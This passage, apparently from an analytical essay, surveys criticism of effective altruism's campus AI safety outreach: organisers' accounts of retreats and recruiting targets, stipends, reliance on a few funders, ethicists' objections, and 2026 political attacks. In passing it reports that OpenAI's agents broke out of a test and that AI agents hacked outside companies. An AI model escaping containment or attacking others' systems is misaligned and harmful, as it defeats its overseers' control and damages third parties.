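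## Criticism from within effective altruism

Some of the sharpest critics of campus outreach have run the groups themselves. They wrote mostly in 2022 and 2023 about EA groups, but many of their objections also apply to AI safety groups, which use the same introductory courses, one-to-one conversations and retreats. Nearly all the evidence is personal experience, which can show that something went wrong at one university but not how often it goes wrong elsewhere.

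### Columbia's president resigns

Dave Banerjee resigned as president of Columbia's EA group in 2023 and left the movement. He had joined despite hearing a rumour that the group was a cult, and at first he loved it. Three months later he flew to San Francisco for an EA conference, where he had about 30 one-to-one conversations, and then attended a retreat for people building longtermist groups. Almost everyone he talked to there thought AI safety was the most important cause. He went home a longtermist and put AI safety first. Several months later, after rereading some of EA's critics, he decided that he "got duped".

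Banerjee allowed that AI might be the most important problem, but he objected to how he and others had come to believe this. People in EA had rewarded him socially for his new opinions without asking for his reasons, yet he had to explain himself once he began to doubt those opinions.

Banerjee thought he had made the same mistake when he was an organiser. In the last week of an introductory fellowship, he asked his five students which problem was most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health, and two said AI safety, although neither had any background in AI. Banerjee pushed those two to apply for conferences, Global Challenges Project workshops and the group's advanced fellowships. He did not follow up with the other three. Looking back, he thought he should have helped the two who chose AI safety examine how they had reached their conclusion.

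Banerjee suspected that the eight-week syllabus itself sorted students by their views. In his admittedly exaggerated summary, the first three weeks cover doing good cheaply, comparing charities and caring about animals, and the next three cover existential risk, longtermism and AI. Students who like the first half but reject the second may wrongly conclude that EA has no place for them. Those who accept the second half stay, and some later teach the next cohort. A group could therefore end up with mostly people worried about AI even if its teachers changed nobody's mind. Banerjee admitted that he was probably overestimating the teachers' influence, because the most involved people tended to hold views close to EA's already. If so, teaching students to reason better would not make the group much more varied.

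The head of CEA's university groups team, replying in a personal capacity, told Banerjee that he was "certainly not alone" and that CEA had been tracking the same problems. CEA staff raised counterarguments when interviewing prospective organisers. Roughly the most common reason for refusing to support a group was that its organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding the arguments for and against them. CEA advised these organisers to read more and apply again. It sometimes misjudged applicants, and it knowingly accepted some with gaps in their understanding because it expected students to learn.

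This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that organisers don't know the objections, but it does less to change their incentives, since an organiser who knows the arguments against longtermism can still spend the term on the two students who already accept it.

The EA co-founder William MacAskill also replied, saying that he had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI, and worried that he would think very differently if he had ended up among different people. He thought local groups were especially prone to this problem because they could easily count new AI safety researchers, but not people who had thought hard and reached their own conclusions. His best guess at a remedy was to give AI safety its own movement, because he feared it would otherwise "end up eating EA".

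Several readers disagreed with the remedy. One thought it would be wrong to push out people who had come to AI safety through EA's own principles, and another worried that separate groups would give people even fewer chances to talk to those who disagreed with them. A third suggested that AI safety did not have to be a movement, since most global health work is done without one.

### What a retreat does to doubts

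Banerjee argued that retreats weaken people's "epistemic immune system", the normal caution that stops them from accepting every clever argument they hear. Participants are in an unfamiliar place, often among strangers, and anyone who contradicts the organisers stands out. For up to five days, they hear confident claims about subjects they know little about. Conversations fill the timetable, so they have no time to look up counterarguments and end up trusting the people around them. By the time they can check the claims at home, they already half believe them.

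Banerjee's own experience only partly supports this. As president, he hosted a retreat for students from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania who were all new to EA, and it persuaded none of them to take EA seriously. He felt he had failed, even though he knew that persuading people was not supposed to be the goal. His reaction is good evidence for what he says about organisers' motives, but the outcome suggests that students can attend a retreat and keep their doubts.

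CEA's head of university groups called retreats "high-variance interventions" and apologised to Banerjee, who had attended one of CEA's, but rejected the idea that retreats work mainly by lowering people's defences. According to the reply, students rarely set aside time to think about big questions, and at a retreat they can meet people who have changed their lives in response to the answers. The head of the team had found the first few retreats intense and often felt out of place, but did not regret going. It had helped to have another community to go back to, with people who would argue against the new ideas.

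One reader had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on thinking more clearly. CFAR had deliberately created the same intense atmosphere to make people more open to changing their minds. The reader had always thought this risky, but found it acceptable because the staff taught methods of reasoning and did not promote conclusions. Many of the staff were convinced that AI could end humanity, but the reader had never heard them apply the techniques to AI safety. The reader became much less keen on continuing the university programmes in their current form after learning that EA groups were using similar settings to steer students towards a particular cause.

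The CFAR comparison suggests asking whether a retreat's organisers would be equally pleased if a participant left with a well-argued case against their cause. This is a more useful test than whether the retreat is intense, because strangers, long days and lack of sleep are common at student retreats of every kind.

### Students who stayed away

One of the criticisms Banerjee reread was *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a May 2022 essay by Theo Hawking about people EA had failed to attract. One of Hawking's friends went to an introductory talk and liked the ideas, but got the impression that she couldn't half-join, so she didn't join. She went on to work in one of the careers 80,000 Hours recommends most highly. Another friend took an introductory fellowship at a different university. The organisers invited criticism in the first session and thanked him for his objections, but gave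 him no satisfying answer. They spent the following weeks building on the claims he had disputed.

Hawking had also kept away from EA at first. The local group offered new students a walk with a committee member who would explain EA and give career advice, which reminded Hawking of student religious societies. Others on campus said confidently that EA was a trick to make students sign away their future income. Hawking came round only after getting to know older members who never tried to convert anyone.

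Some of the recruiting methods were calculated. Organisers read introductory speeches from scripts and recorded details of their conversations with students, without asking them, in the kind of database that sales teams use to track customers. One organiser admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves.

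Hawking blamed this on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The movement's leaders wanted a larger community that also reasoned well and worked together, but by the time this goal reached student organisers, it had become an instruction to produce more "highly engaged EAs". Organisers can count those at the end of the year, but nobody keeps track of the students who raised a good objection and left.

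Hawking illustrated the effect with two imaginary students. Alice has heard many strange ideas argued well, so she disputes the premises and suspends judgement. Bob arrives at university without much direction, would like someone to tell him what to do, and finds the arguments thrilling. An organiser who wants ten recruits by summer will have more success with Bob, who may then become an organiser and look for others like himself. If many groups favour students like Bob, the whole movement gradually becomes more like him.

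This could happen even if every organiser were honest, and it would harm EA by its own standards. In a recent survey, the movement's leaders ranked technical AI expertise sixth among the kinds of talent they wanted more of, below government experts, managers and people who could work out what mattered most. Hawking thought people with these higher-ranked talents were less likely than most to adopt a new worldview in a few weeks. Hawking accepted that complete commitment might be worth pursuing for AI safety, because one person working on the problem could be worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who merely thought it sounded important.

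A long-standing organiser in Cambridge, England, shared the concern and gave rough numbers. At a freshers' fair, volunteers at a related group's stall just past the EA stall overheard about ten groups of three students call EA a cult, out of perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people who walked by. That is only 1% to 2%, but the volunteers could not hear everyone, and many students who thought the same would have said nothing.

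Another reader did not want to change course because of "a few sarcastic teenagers" and wanted to hear from capable people who had studied EA seriously and then declined to join. This reader also noted that Alice and Bob were invented. One could just as easily imagine a sceptic who joins because people in EA enjoy argument, and an aimless student who joins the group at the next stall instead. The objection is fair, because Hawking described a plausible mechanism and several real people who fit it, but did not show that the groups lose more Alices than Bobs. Hawking suggested offering pizza to students who had dropped out of introductory fellowships if they would explain why they left, which would be a cheap way to start finding out.

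Hawking also wanted experienced people to coach and monitor organisers, especially those who recruited unusually fast. When CEA was starting its accelerator programme for new groups, a staff member told a dissatisfied organiser that CEA had the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff for around 100 groups and could not keep up with each one. CEA was hiring, and expected the new programme to add much more oversight. The organiser thought even 25 staff might not be too many.

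### Money and who it attracts

Hawking's essay appeared during a short, intense argument about money. In April 2022, a forum user called CitizenTen warned in *The vultures are circling* that people had begun pretending to care about EA's causes to get grants. CitizenTen claimed to know 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary, and to have heard of online groups devoted to gaming the application process. The post gave the Atlas Fellowship's $50,000 scholarships as an example of a prize big enough to make teenagers cheat. As the rewards grow, more applicants will be people who are good at telling funders what they want to hear. Interviewers will catch some of them, but if enough apply, others will get through.

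When readers asked for evidence, CitizenTen replied that the evidence was "just hearsay, anecdotes, and people that I've talked to" and that the problem was not yet common. The post had said that sincere applicants far outnumbered the others. The following month, Ben Kuhn's *The biggest risk of free-spending EA* (2022) made a similar argument about people who did not share EA's values at all and saw it as a source of easy money. This worried Kuhn more than the concerns others had raised, that money would look bad or cloud the judgement of well-meaning people.

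CitizenTen opposed the two obvious remedies, arguing that funding only safe projects would make EA as timid as other institutions and that testing whether applicants agree with EA would damage its habit of open argument. A few months later, Open Philanthropy adopted a version of such a test when it looked for organisers who were committed to its goals. These tests may keep out some opportunists, but others can learn to give the expected answers, and the tests also screen out people who admit their doubts.

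Banerjee also criticised organisers' pay. He said he had received "an outrageous amount of money" to run a student club, and that it had not made him take the job more seriously. He doubted that the money made other organisers work much longer either, since most came from wealthy families. He expected the campus newspaper to publish a hostile article if it found out. He proposed paying only students who needed the money, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour.

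Open Philanthropy's surveys later found that he was wrong about the hours, which did increase, but right that the payments put other students off. CEA's head of university groups said that a stipend had helped them as a student, because they could spend time on their group instead of on several part-time jobs. They turned the stipend down in their final semester, when they no longer needed it. CEA found it hard to check whether organisers needed the money. It had required organisers to request its own stipends, and it held back part of the money until the end of the semester to make sure they had done the work.

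Pay can also make it harder for organisers to change their minds, because those who stop believing in the cause could lose their income. Banerjee did not say this had happened to him. Others thought the whole movement had the same problem.

### Depending on a few funders

About ten effective altruists published *Doing EA Better* (2023) anonymously because they feared for their careers. Most of them worked on existential risk, a field that had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy and, before its collapse, FTX. The funders knew each other well, so the group reasoned that someone who admitted to unorthodox views in one application might never get money from any of them. They wrote that the only safe strategy for most people was "to keep your mouth shut".

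The group cited an entry to an EA criticism contest, submitted before FTX collapsed, that warned about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires like Sam Bankman-Fried. The entrant used a pseudonym for fear of the consequences and did not win a prize. Funders had said publicly that they welcomed disagreement. The group believed the funders were sincere but could not rely on their promise, because grantmakers and grant recipients seemed to think so much alike.

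*We are incredibly homogenous*, an extract with suggested reforms, applies the same criticism to universities, arguing that EA aims its recruitment drives at the kind of student it already has. It asks funders to support groups at a wider range of universities and to give more weight to the quality of a proposal than to the prestige of the university. It also asks student groups to include more work by outsiders on their reading lists. CEA's programme for "focus universities", which had already closed, is an example of the approach it criticises.

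Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford, had made a related argument in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, drawing on her experience between 2015 and 2020. People who agree can work together quickly, so an organisation that wants results will prefer recruits who share its outlook. Its leaders then fund people who think like them, those who disagree leave or keep quiet, and the organisation loses the people most likely to notice its mistakes. Members had told Cremer privately that they shared her worries but feared losing respect or funding if they said so.

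In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalls that a senior effective altruist approached her in 2018, when she was finishing a biology degree, and suggested she move across the Atlantic to trade cryptocurrency to raise money for the movement's causes. She agreed to fly to Oxford and meet Bankman-Fried, who had just founded a trading firm. A central figure in EA had picked all the candidates.

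The following year, someone leaked her a draft from CEA. It proposed that staff score people at EA conferences on qualities such as IQ, integrity and being "value-aligned", and share a list of promising people with 80,000 Hours. The highest scores went to people working on AI or at EA organisations, and low scores to people working on poverty or climate change. The person responsible told her that CEA had discarded the idea, so the draft shows only how some staff thought about recruits in 2019.

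Some replies to Cremer's earlier essay defended agreement among effective altruists. One reader compared longtermists to an interest group that speaks for future people, and argued that EA would need to be far more diverse if it were going to decide humanity's future, but that an interest group could reasonably value efficiency. Another said that people became more sceptical, and deferred less to leaders, the closer they were to the work. This may reassure people inside the field, but it is less reassuring about campus groups, whose members are mostly the newcomers this reader thought most likely to defer.

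The FTX Future Fund tried to spread the power to make grants by letting outsiders recommend them, an experiment Cremer welcomed. But *Doing EA Better* objected that the fund chose those outsiders itself, mostly from people who shared its views, and kept the final say. *If EA community building could be net negative what follows*, written after FTX's collapse, proposes that large donors support community building for a limited time. Groups would have to find money elsewhere, which would show whether anyone outside the movement valued them. A student club with unpaid organisers and modest costs might pass that test, but programmes with expensive workshops and salaried staff would find it harder.

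### Recruiters who recruit recruiters

The same post argues that any social movement tends to overvalue its growth and undervalue its original goals. Community building can also compete with the work itself for talented people. If recruiting two people does more good than doing the job oneself, the same reasoning applies to each recruit, and if everyone follows it, nobody does the job.

Suppose a recruiter finds two people a year, and anyone who becomes a recruiter also finds two a year, starting the following year. Under one policy, both recruits always become researchers. Under another, one becomes a researcher and the other a recruiter. Under a third, both become recruiters.

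| Researcher-years of work completed by the end of | Both do research | One of each | Everyone recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Year 5 | 20 | 26 | 0 |

Training some recruiters produces a net benefit only in the fifth year, even on the generous assumption that each one finds two good people every year. This delay is a problem for funders who expect transformative AI soon.

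Outreach has not taken over the field, since most of Kairos's organisers want to become researchers. AI safety also has a reason to recruit more than other causes do. In the discussion of Banerjee's resignation, one reader pointed out that donors who care about global poverty can pay people outside the movement to hand out bed nets, whereas those who care about existential risk need people who understand the problem well enough to work out what should be done. Another reader called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because nobody would learn what a community devoted to poverty could achieve if EA never tried to build one.

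Another worry is that full-time recruiters know too little about the work they recruit for. One researcher, who had earlier helped build the field, described people who got stuck after finishing BlueDot's introductory course a few years ago. They had the impression that a series of courses would make them AI safety researchers, but found that becoming one was much harder. The researcher thought recruiters would give better guidance if they first spent six months on their own research, preferably on something unusual enough that it might fail.

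### Which complaints the 2025 changes answer

The grant changes that took effect in 2025 dealt most directly with pay. Undergraduate organisers no longer receive stipends, so new organisers don't have to defend being paid to other students or risk losing income if they change their minds. But students who organised instead of taking a paid job have lost the support that CEA's head of university groups once found so useful. Banerjee's proposal to pay organisers according to need would have preserved that support.

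Separating AI safety groups from EA groups is close to what MacAskill recommended. It also makes recruitment more open, because students who join an AI safety group already know its subject. Students at Columbia could join a course about doing good and learn that the course's answer was AI only in the sixth week. However, an AI safety group has even less reason than an EA group to ask whether AI deserves priority. Kairos's mentors talk to new organisers regularly and so provide some of the supervision that CEA's 1.5 staff could not.

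The changes did much less to address concerns about targets. Kairos still counts how many former participants work full-time in AI safety, and it values short workshops because they get people to switch careers. Funders have good reason to want this information, but these are the kind of measures Hawking warned about, and they don't show whether the people who switched had good reasons, or who left after the first session. The funding has not become much more independent either. Kairos and CEA now decide which groups receive the money, but most of it still comes from Coefficient Giving.

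The argument about opportunists has started again. In December 2025, a writer called jenn wrote in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* that Anthropic employees might soon have a lot of money to donate, and that EA had barely begun to discuss the effects of sudden wealth when FTX collapsed. *Maybe this will sound impolite, but are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* questions whether it is wise to advertise an expected $37 billion to $100 billion in new philanthropy, and quotes CitizenTen's warning at length. CitizenTen could accept newcomers who treated the work as "just another job", but worried about real scammers.

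## Criticism from AI ethicists, academics and political opponents

People outside effective altruism accuse it of nearly opposite things. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, blamed it in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) for a race to build harmful AI systems. The Trump administration accuses it of trying to hold AI back. Other critics complain that its money mostly goes to its own members, or that it is too close to the AI companies to stop them. Campus outreach is central to only some of these complaints.

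### The Washington Post investigation

In July 2023, Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post that technology donors were recruiting students to fight rogue AI. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within a year and a half, and Open Philanthropy was paying many of the students who led them. The groups trained members in machine learning and helped them find jobs at AI start-ups or safety nonprofits. Grants, travel, shared offices and early leadership roles helped hold the community together.

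Tiku traced the strategy to 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority. Karnofsky wrote then that people had little status or money to gain by working on it. By Tiku's account, Open Philanthropy therefore set out to train young people who would enter the top companies and press for change from inside.

Gebru and other AI ethicists argued that fear of rogue AI drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage and models that use artists' work without paying for it. Gebru told the Post that "the conversation is just hijacked". In her 2022 essay, she had pointed to career advice as part of the problem. 80,000 Hours listed technical AI safety research and AI governance as its top two careers, and the movement's billionaires funded attempts to prevent an AI apocalypse. A student who wanted to work on AI's effects on society would therefore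 find more advice and money for preventing a catastrophe than for addressing other harms.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, made a similar complaint about research funding in a 2025 position paper. It cited $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research focused on alignment, and OpenAI's grants for work on superhuman AI. AlgorithmWatch wanted people to concentrate on holding those who build and use AI accountable.

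Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told the Post that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response. But he thought that both it and the catastrophic risks arose from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. Open Philanthropy had focused on the catastrophic risks because other people neglected them as speculative, much as they had neglected pandemics before the coronavirus.

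In a longer public reply, Open Philanthropy's staff added a comparison with climate change. They argued that people who worry about a large rise in sea level are not distracting anyone from the extreme weather already happening. They thought safety and ethics researchers were likewise "pulling in the same direction", towards guardrails that could help with both kinds of harm.

Levine's explanation fits some of the ethicists' examples better than others. A mortgage algorithm that discriminates by race may well be doing something its designers did not want. But a company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them, or a government with a working surveillance system, already has the system it wanted. Making AI follow its designers' intentions more closely would not help the artists or the people under surveillance. The climate comparison has a similar weakness, because cutting emissions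 limits both extreme weather and rising seas, while a law that made companies pay artists would do little about rogue AI.

Some prominent people who fear an AI catastrophe openly rank the two concerns. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a paper on race and AI safety research, quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once humans are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". The competition may be more serious on campus than Open Philanthropy's comparison suggests, because a student with one free evening a week will probably join only one club, whereas a newspaper or a government can deal with both subjects.

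### How much money students received

The Post reported that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into building a talent pipeline to fight rogue AI. Open Philanthropy replied that this was roughly all it had spent on AI in eight years, and that under 5% had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. That is less than $25 million. Tiku had made clear that the larger sum also covered think tanks, YouTube channels, prize competitions and research, but calling it all a talent pipeline could easily mislead readers about what student clubs cost.

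The 5% figure could also be misleading, because Open Philanthropy launched its fellowship for student organisers in August 2022 and so had no such programme for about seven of the eight years. Student activities probably took a larger share in the last year, but Open Philanthropy did not give a figure for that year alone.

Open Philanthropy also objected to the Post's statement that student leaders could receive as much as $80,000 a year. It paid organisers in proportion to their hours, so only someone who took a gap year to organise full-time in an expensive city might get that much. The Post's figure was accurate as a maximum, but most organisers received far less.

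The Post's figure of up to $100,000 a year for group expenses was also not typical. It matches the allowance for Century Fellows who supported student groups, so Tiku may have combined the terms of two programmes. Open Philanthropy replied that nearly all its groups had much smaller budgets, and gave one American organiser's costs as typical. These came to about $7,500, made up of about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for reading material, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat.

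These corrections make the student groups look much less lavish, but they do not address Gebru's objection to donors' choice of which kinds of harm to fund work on. A club can influence what its members study while spending little more than the cost of food and books.

### Forums instead of expert review

Paul Edwards, who helped design Stanford's class on human extinction, saw the movement's online forums as a kind of peer review, in which authors revised their posts in response to comments. He liked how readable the posts were, but thought the process lacked the precision of expert review. Edwards had recently served on the United Nations' main climate panel, whose reports go through several rounds of expert review.

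His objection matters for students because their reading lists draw on the forums. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a core reading in Ngo's course and a required one at MIT, began as a forum post. By Silva and Oduro's count, safety researchers publish much more at peer-reviewed conferences than they did in 2020. This only partly answers the objection, because reviewers of a technical paper check its methods and results, but not usually the forecasts and moral arguments that persuade students to enter the field.

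Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, and four colleagues studied how the community produces and spreads its ideas. Their 2024 paper in *First Monday* describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds online forums about how to do the most good. She then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. Eventually she realises that the community that shaped her decisions also influences how companies, universities, journalists and governments think about AI.

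The study is a qualitative analysis of four parts of the community's work. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, announcing a talk by Ahmed on the research, listed them as AI forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and community building through forums and career advice. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the community's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a prize competition can draw newcomers into the field and also produce papers for its members to discuss.

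They conclude that the community will keep influencing debates about AI because its members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. It had already survived the collapse of FTX, one of its main funders. In their view, anyone who wants to evaluate the community's claims needs to understand how it combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge.

Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities, including AI ethics, in depth, so their study cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. AI ethics also has conferences, shared commitments and donors, and Ahmed had previously worked at the AI Now Institute, which is part of that community. The paper plausibly describes how a student might absorb a whole way of thinking along with a career plan, but the student is invented, so her example is not evidence of how many real students follow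 the same path.

### Gebru and Torres on the movement's roots

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a more hostile argument in First Monday in April 2024. They grouped seven overlapping ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of several of these look forward to technology that would carry humanity far beyond its present limits. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an attempt to explain why so many people in AI want to build AGI.

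The argument starts with the Anglo-American eugenicists of the twentieth century, who ranked people by supposed intelligence and wanted to improve the human stock. Gebru and Torres link them to the transhumanists, and the transhumanists to the later movements, through shared thinkers, organisations and assumptions about IQ. People from these movements then helped to found and fund the effort to build AGI. Gebru and Torres place those who promise that AGI will bring utopia in the same tradition as those who warn that it could kill everyone. They argue that both groups treat AGI as so important that discrimination against living people seems minor.

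Gebru and Torres also make a practical argument that does not depend on the link to eugenics. They say engineers can properly test a system built for a defined task, but not one that is supposed to do everything. They therefore want researchers to build AI for specific purposes instead of trying to make AGI safe.

Silva and Oduro take up the historical argument and ask whose suffering AI safety researchers count as a catastrophe. They observe that most leading AI companies' safety frameworks set no threshold at which racial discrimination by a model would trigger safeguards, although Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discrimination. Silva did most of the work during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, which suggests that fellowships can train the field's critics as well as its supporters.

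Ozy Brennan argued in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to EA, that when Gebru and Torres write about TESCREAL, they treat different philosophies as a single movement and take thought experiments out of context. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh likened the TESCREAL idea to a conspiracy theory and defended a left-wing tradition of futurism that it leaves out.

Even if Gebru and Torres have the history right, it is not evidence of whether an advanced AI system would escape human control, which depends on the system. The history is more relevant to which harms people in the field take seriously and who feels welcome there. Mukobi, who identifies as biracial, saw Bostrom's message insulting Black people as his failure, not the movement's. Gebru and Torres would presumably call the message a symptom of the movement's origins.

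### Recruiting under another name

*Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, published on the website Techdirt, accuses the movement of using global poverty to attract people and then moving them on to fears about AI. Banerjee makes a similar complaint about the introductory course at Columbia. The accusation fits today's recruits less well. 34th Street (2026) describes a new generation of students who attended EA-linked summer camps in high school and then joined EA clubs at university, so many of them probably knew about the movement's interest in AI before they signed up.

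AI safety groups invite the reverse complaint, because their subject is obvious from their names but their connection to EA may not be. Mukobi's email to Stanford students, for instance, did not mention it. An organiser could reasonably reply that the case for worrying about AI does not depend on EA, so an invitation to a seminar need not mention it. Students still have an interest in knowing who pays for the food and who chose the reading, and a sentence on the group's website would be enough.

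Mukobi told Tiku he understood why some people found the movement cultish. The Global Challenges Project, which ran the expenses-paid workshops, told visitors to its home page that they were "right to be skeptical of these claims". Luby, Edwards's teaching partner, said nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns about AI.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Some technology investors disliked the campus groups for a different reason. In 2023, the Post cited the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among those who thought that hyping fears of AI would impede progress. The Trump administration adopted the same view in 2026. That September, after several leading figures in AI called for slower development, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser and venture capitalist, said groups linked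 to EA formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose push for regulation could handicap the United States.

A memo that circulated in the White House that month claimed that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote it. The memo, which is not mainly about student groups, names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, as builders of the EA network. Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. The memo also accuses the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare.

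Shyam Sankar, a longtime executive at the defence software company Palantir, called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026). He compared its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group who believe they know where history is going and expect everyone else to comply.

Justin Wang tried to document such a network in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), an investigation for the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. He alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. His evidence begins on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test. Two days later, two members of Congress who had received donations connected to Anthropic introduced AI bills. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies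 signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the development of automated AI.

Two nonprofits had helped to organise the letter, and Wang connects both to EA. A leader of one, for example, had used the EA Forum since 2015, spoken at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked for a philanthropy that had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Another leader had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress.

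These connections show that some people behind the letter had ties to EA and its donors, but not that anyone planned the campaign before the incident. The dates fit equally well with people reacting quickly to alarming news, and one of the two members of Congress cited the break-in as the reason for his bill. The ties were also through jobs, donations and conference talks, not student groups.

EA's donors pay to increase the number of people who worry about AI, and Coefficient Giving says so openly. Calling the alarm manufactured is a stronger claim, because it implies that people would have little to worry about without the donors. OpenAI's disclosure is hard to reconcile with that implication. Curi and Caputo also report that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies.

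Nolan and Forlini suggest that opponents of regulation are behind the attacks and hope to discredit the public's broader anxiety about AI before it turns into law. If so, the campaign had not worked by late September. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began.

### How the movement answered

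In an AFP report carried by eNCA, Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, said EA's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He wanted to use the attention to explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even though this sometimes left nobody to tell its story.

Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at an EA conference in New York, recalled that he had found the movement's turn towards AI a little off-putting. He now thought he had been wrong, and that without EA's pioneers nobody would take AI safety very seriously. Sankar holds the movement equally responsible for the debate but blames it for this, and the two disagree about whether the danger is real.

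*The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), a reply in Peter Singer's newsletter, defended the movement's record on charity. Jamil wrote that GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion to charities that it expected to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to the claim that effective altruists care more about shrimp than about people, but it does not explain why donors should pay to train students in AI safety.

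### Is the movement funding itself?

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis describes EA as an insular subculture around the technology industry. He finds the movement's original pitch appealing, and he thinks many critics go wrong by taking it at face value. In his view, EA's founding principles now matter less than providing "a playground and safety net" for a privileged few. He argues that AI safety funding lets donors spread money around a self-selecting community through conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

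Davis supports this with Coefficient Giving's grants for 2025. Of roughly $840 million, nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Robinson's claim that global health has received much more money than AI for many years may be true of the whole movement over a long period, but in 2025 its biggest grantmaker gave far more to AI safety than to global health.

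The contrast is even greater for training. Bergal's team gave away at least $150 million that year, about as much as Davis counts for all of global health and development. The two figures come from different sources that may classify grants differently, but recruitment is clearly no longer a minor expense.

Any funder that trains people for a small field will pay many of its own future colleagues, as a cancer charity does when it supports young cancer researchers. The charge of self-dealing would be stronger if people could get the money only by agreeing with the funder, or if the work benefited nobody else. Open Philanthropy did look for organisers who shared its goals, which supports Davis's criticism. But "playground" is a poor description of a student group whose undergraduate organisers now work unpaid. It fits better later in the career path, where Kairos advertises senior jobs at $140,000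 or more.

Davis also argues that AI safety fails Coefficient Giving's own tests for choosing causes. He says it is not tractable, because nobody has a robust technical plan for making advanced AI safe. But Coefficient Giving asks how much further funding would help, and money can be useful long before anyone has a complete solution. He says it is not neglected either, because Anthropic, which he calls a leading AI safety organisation, had just begun selling shares to the public at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. That valuation mostly reflects what investors expect Anthropic to earn from AI, and is a poor measure of how much anyone spends on preventing a catastrophe. The growth in philanthropic money for AI safety would have supported his argument better, because that is how Coefficient Giving measures neglectedness.

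Davis's criticism of the research itself is harder to dismiss. He lists several lines of safety work, including interpretability and training models on human feedback, that have made AI systems perform better without solving alignment. A fellowship that teaches students these techniques also trains potential employees for companies whose products the movement fears.

### Too close to the companies?

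In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls EA a dangerous cult and Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Torres expected the sale of Anthropic's shares to bring the movement billions of dollars.

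Several people behind campus outreach have ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of the student groups, was an early investor. Karnofsky, who made the original case for Open Philanthropy's work on AI, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Robinson has served on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have significant control over the company, while also running the charity that supports EA's student groups. Anthropic's success could therefore benefit people who fund or shape the outreach, though these ties don't show that anyone steers students towards the company.

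Anthropic's leaders play down the company's relationship with effective altruism (EA). Daniela Amodei has said of EA, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Dario Amodei insists that he is not a member, according to Curi and Caputo. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said EA was "not a theme of the organization", although she was one of the first 100 people to sign Giving What We Can's pledge.

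The practical question for a student is whether someone who goes from a campus group to an AI company can still oppose what the company does. According to Tiku, Open Philanthropy hoped its recruits would change companies from inside. Williams doubts that a movement so close to the industry can stop it. *Pacing the Frontier* is some evidence against his view, because the 1,300 people who signed it were working in the industry they asked the government to slow down. It is evidence whether or not any of them came through a student group.

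## Does the outreach bring in people who would not have come anyway?

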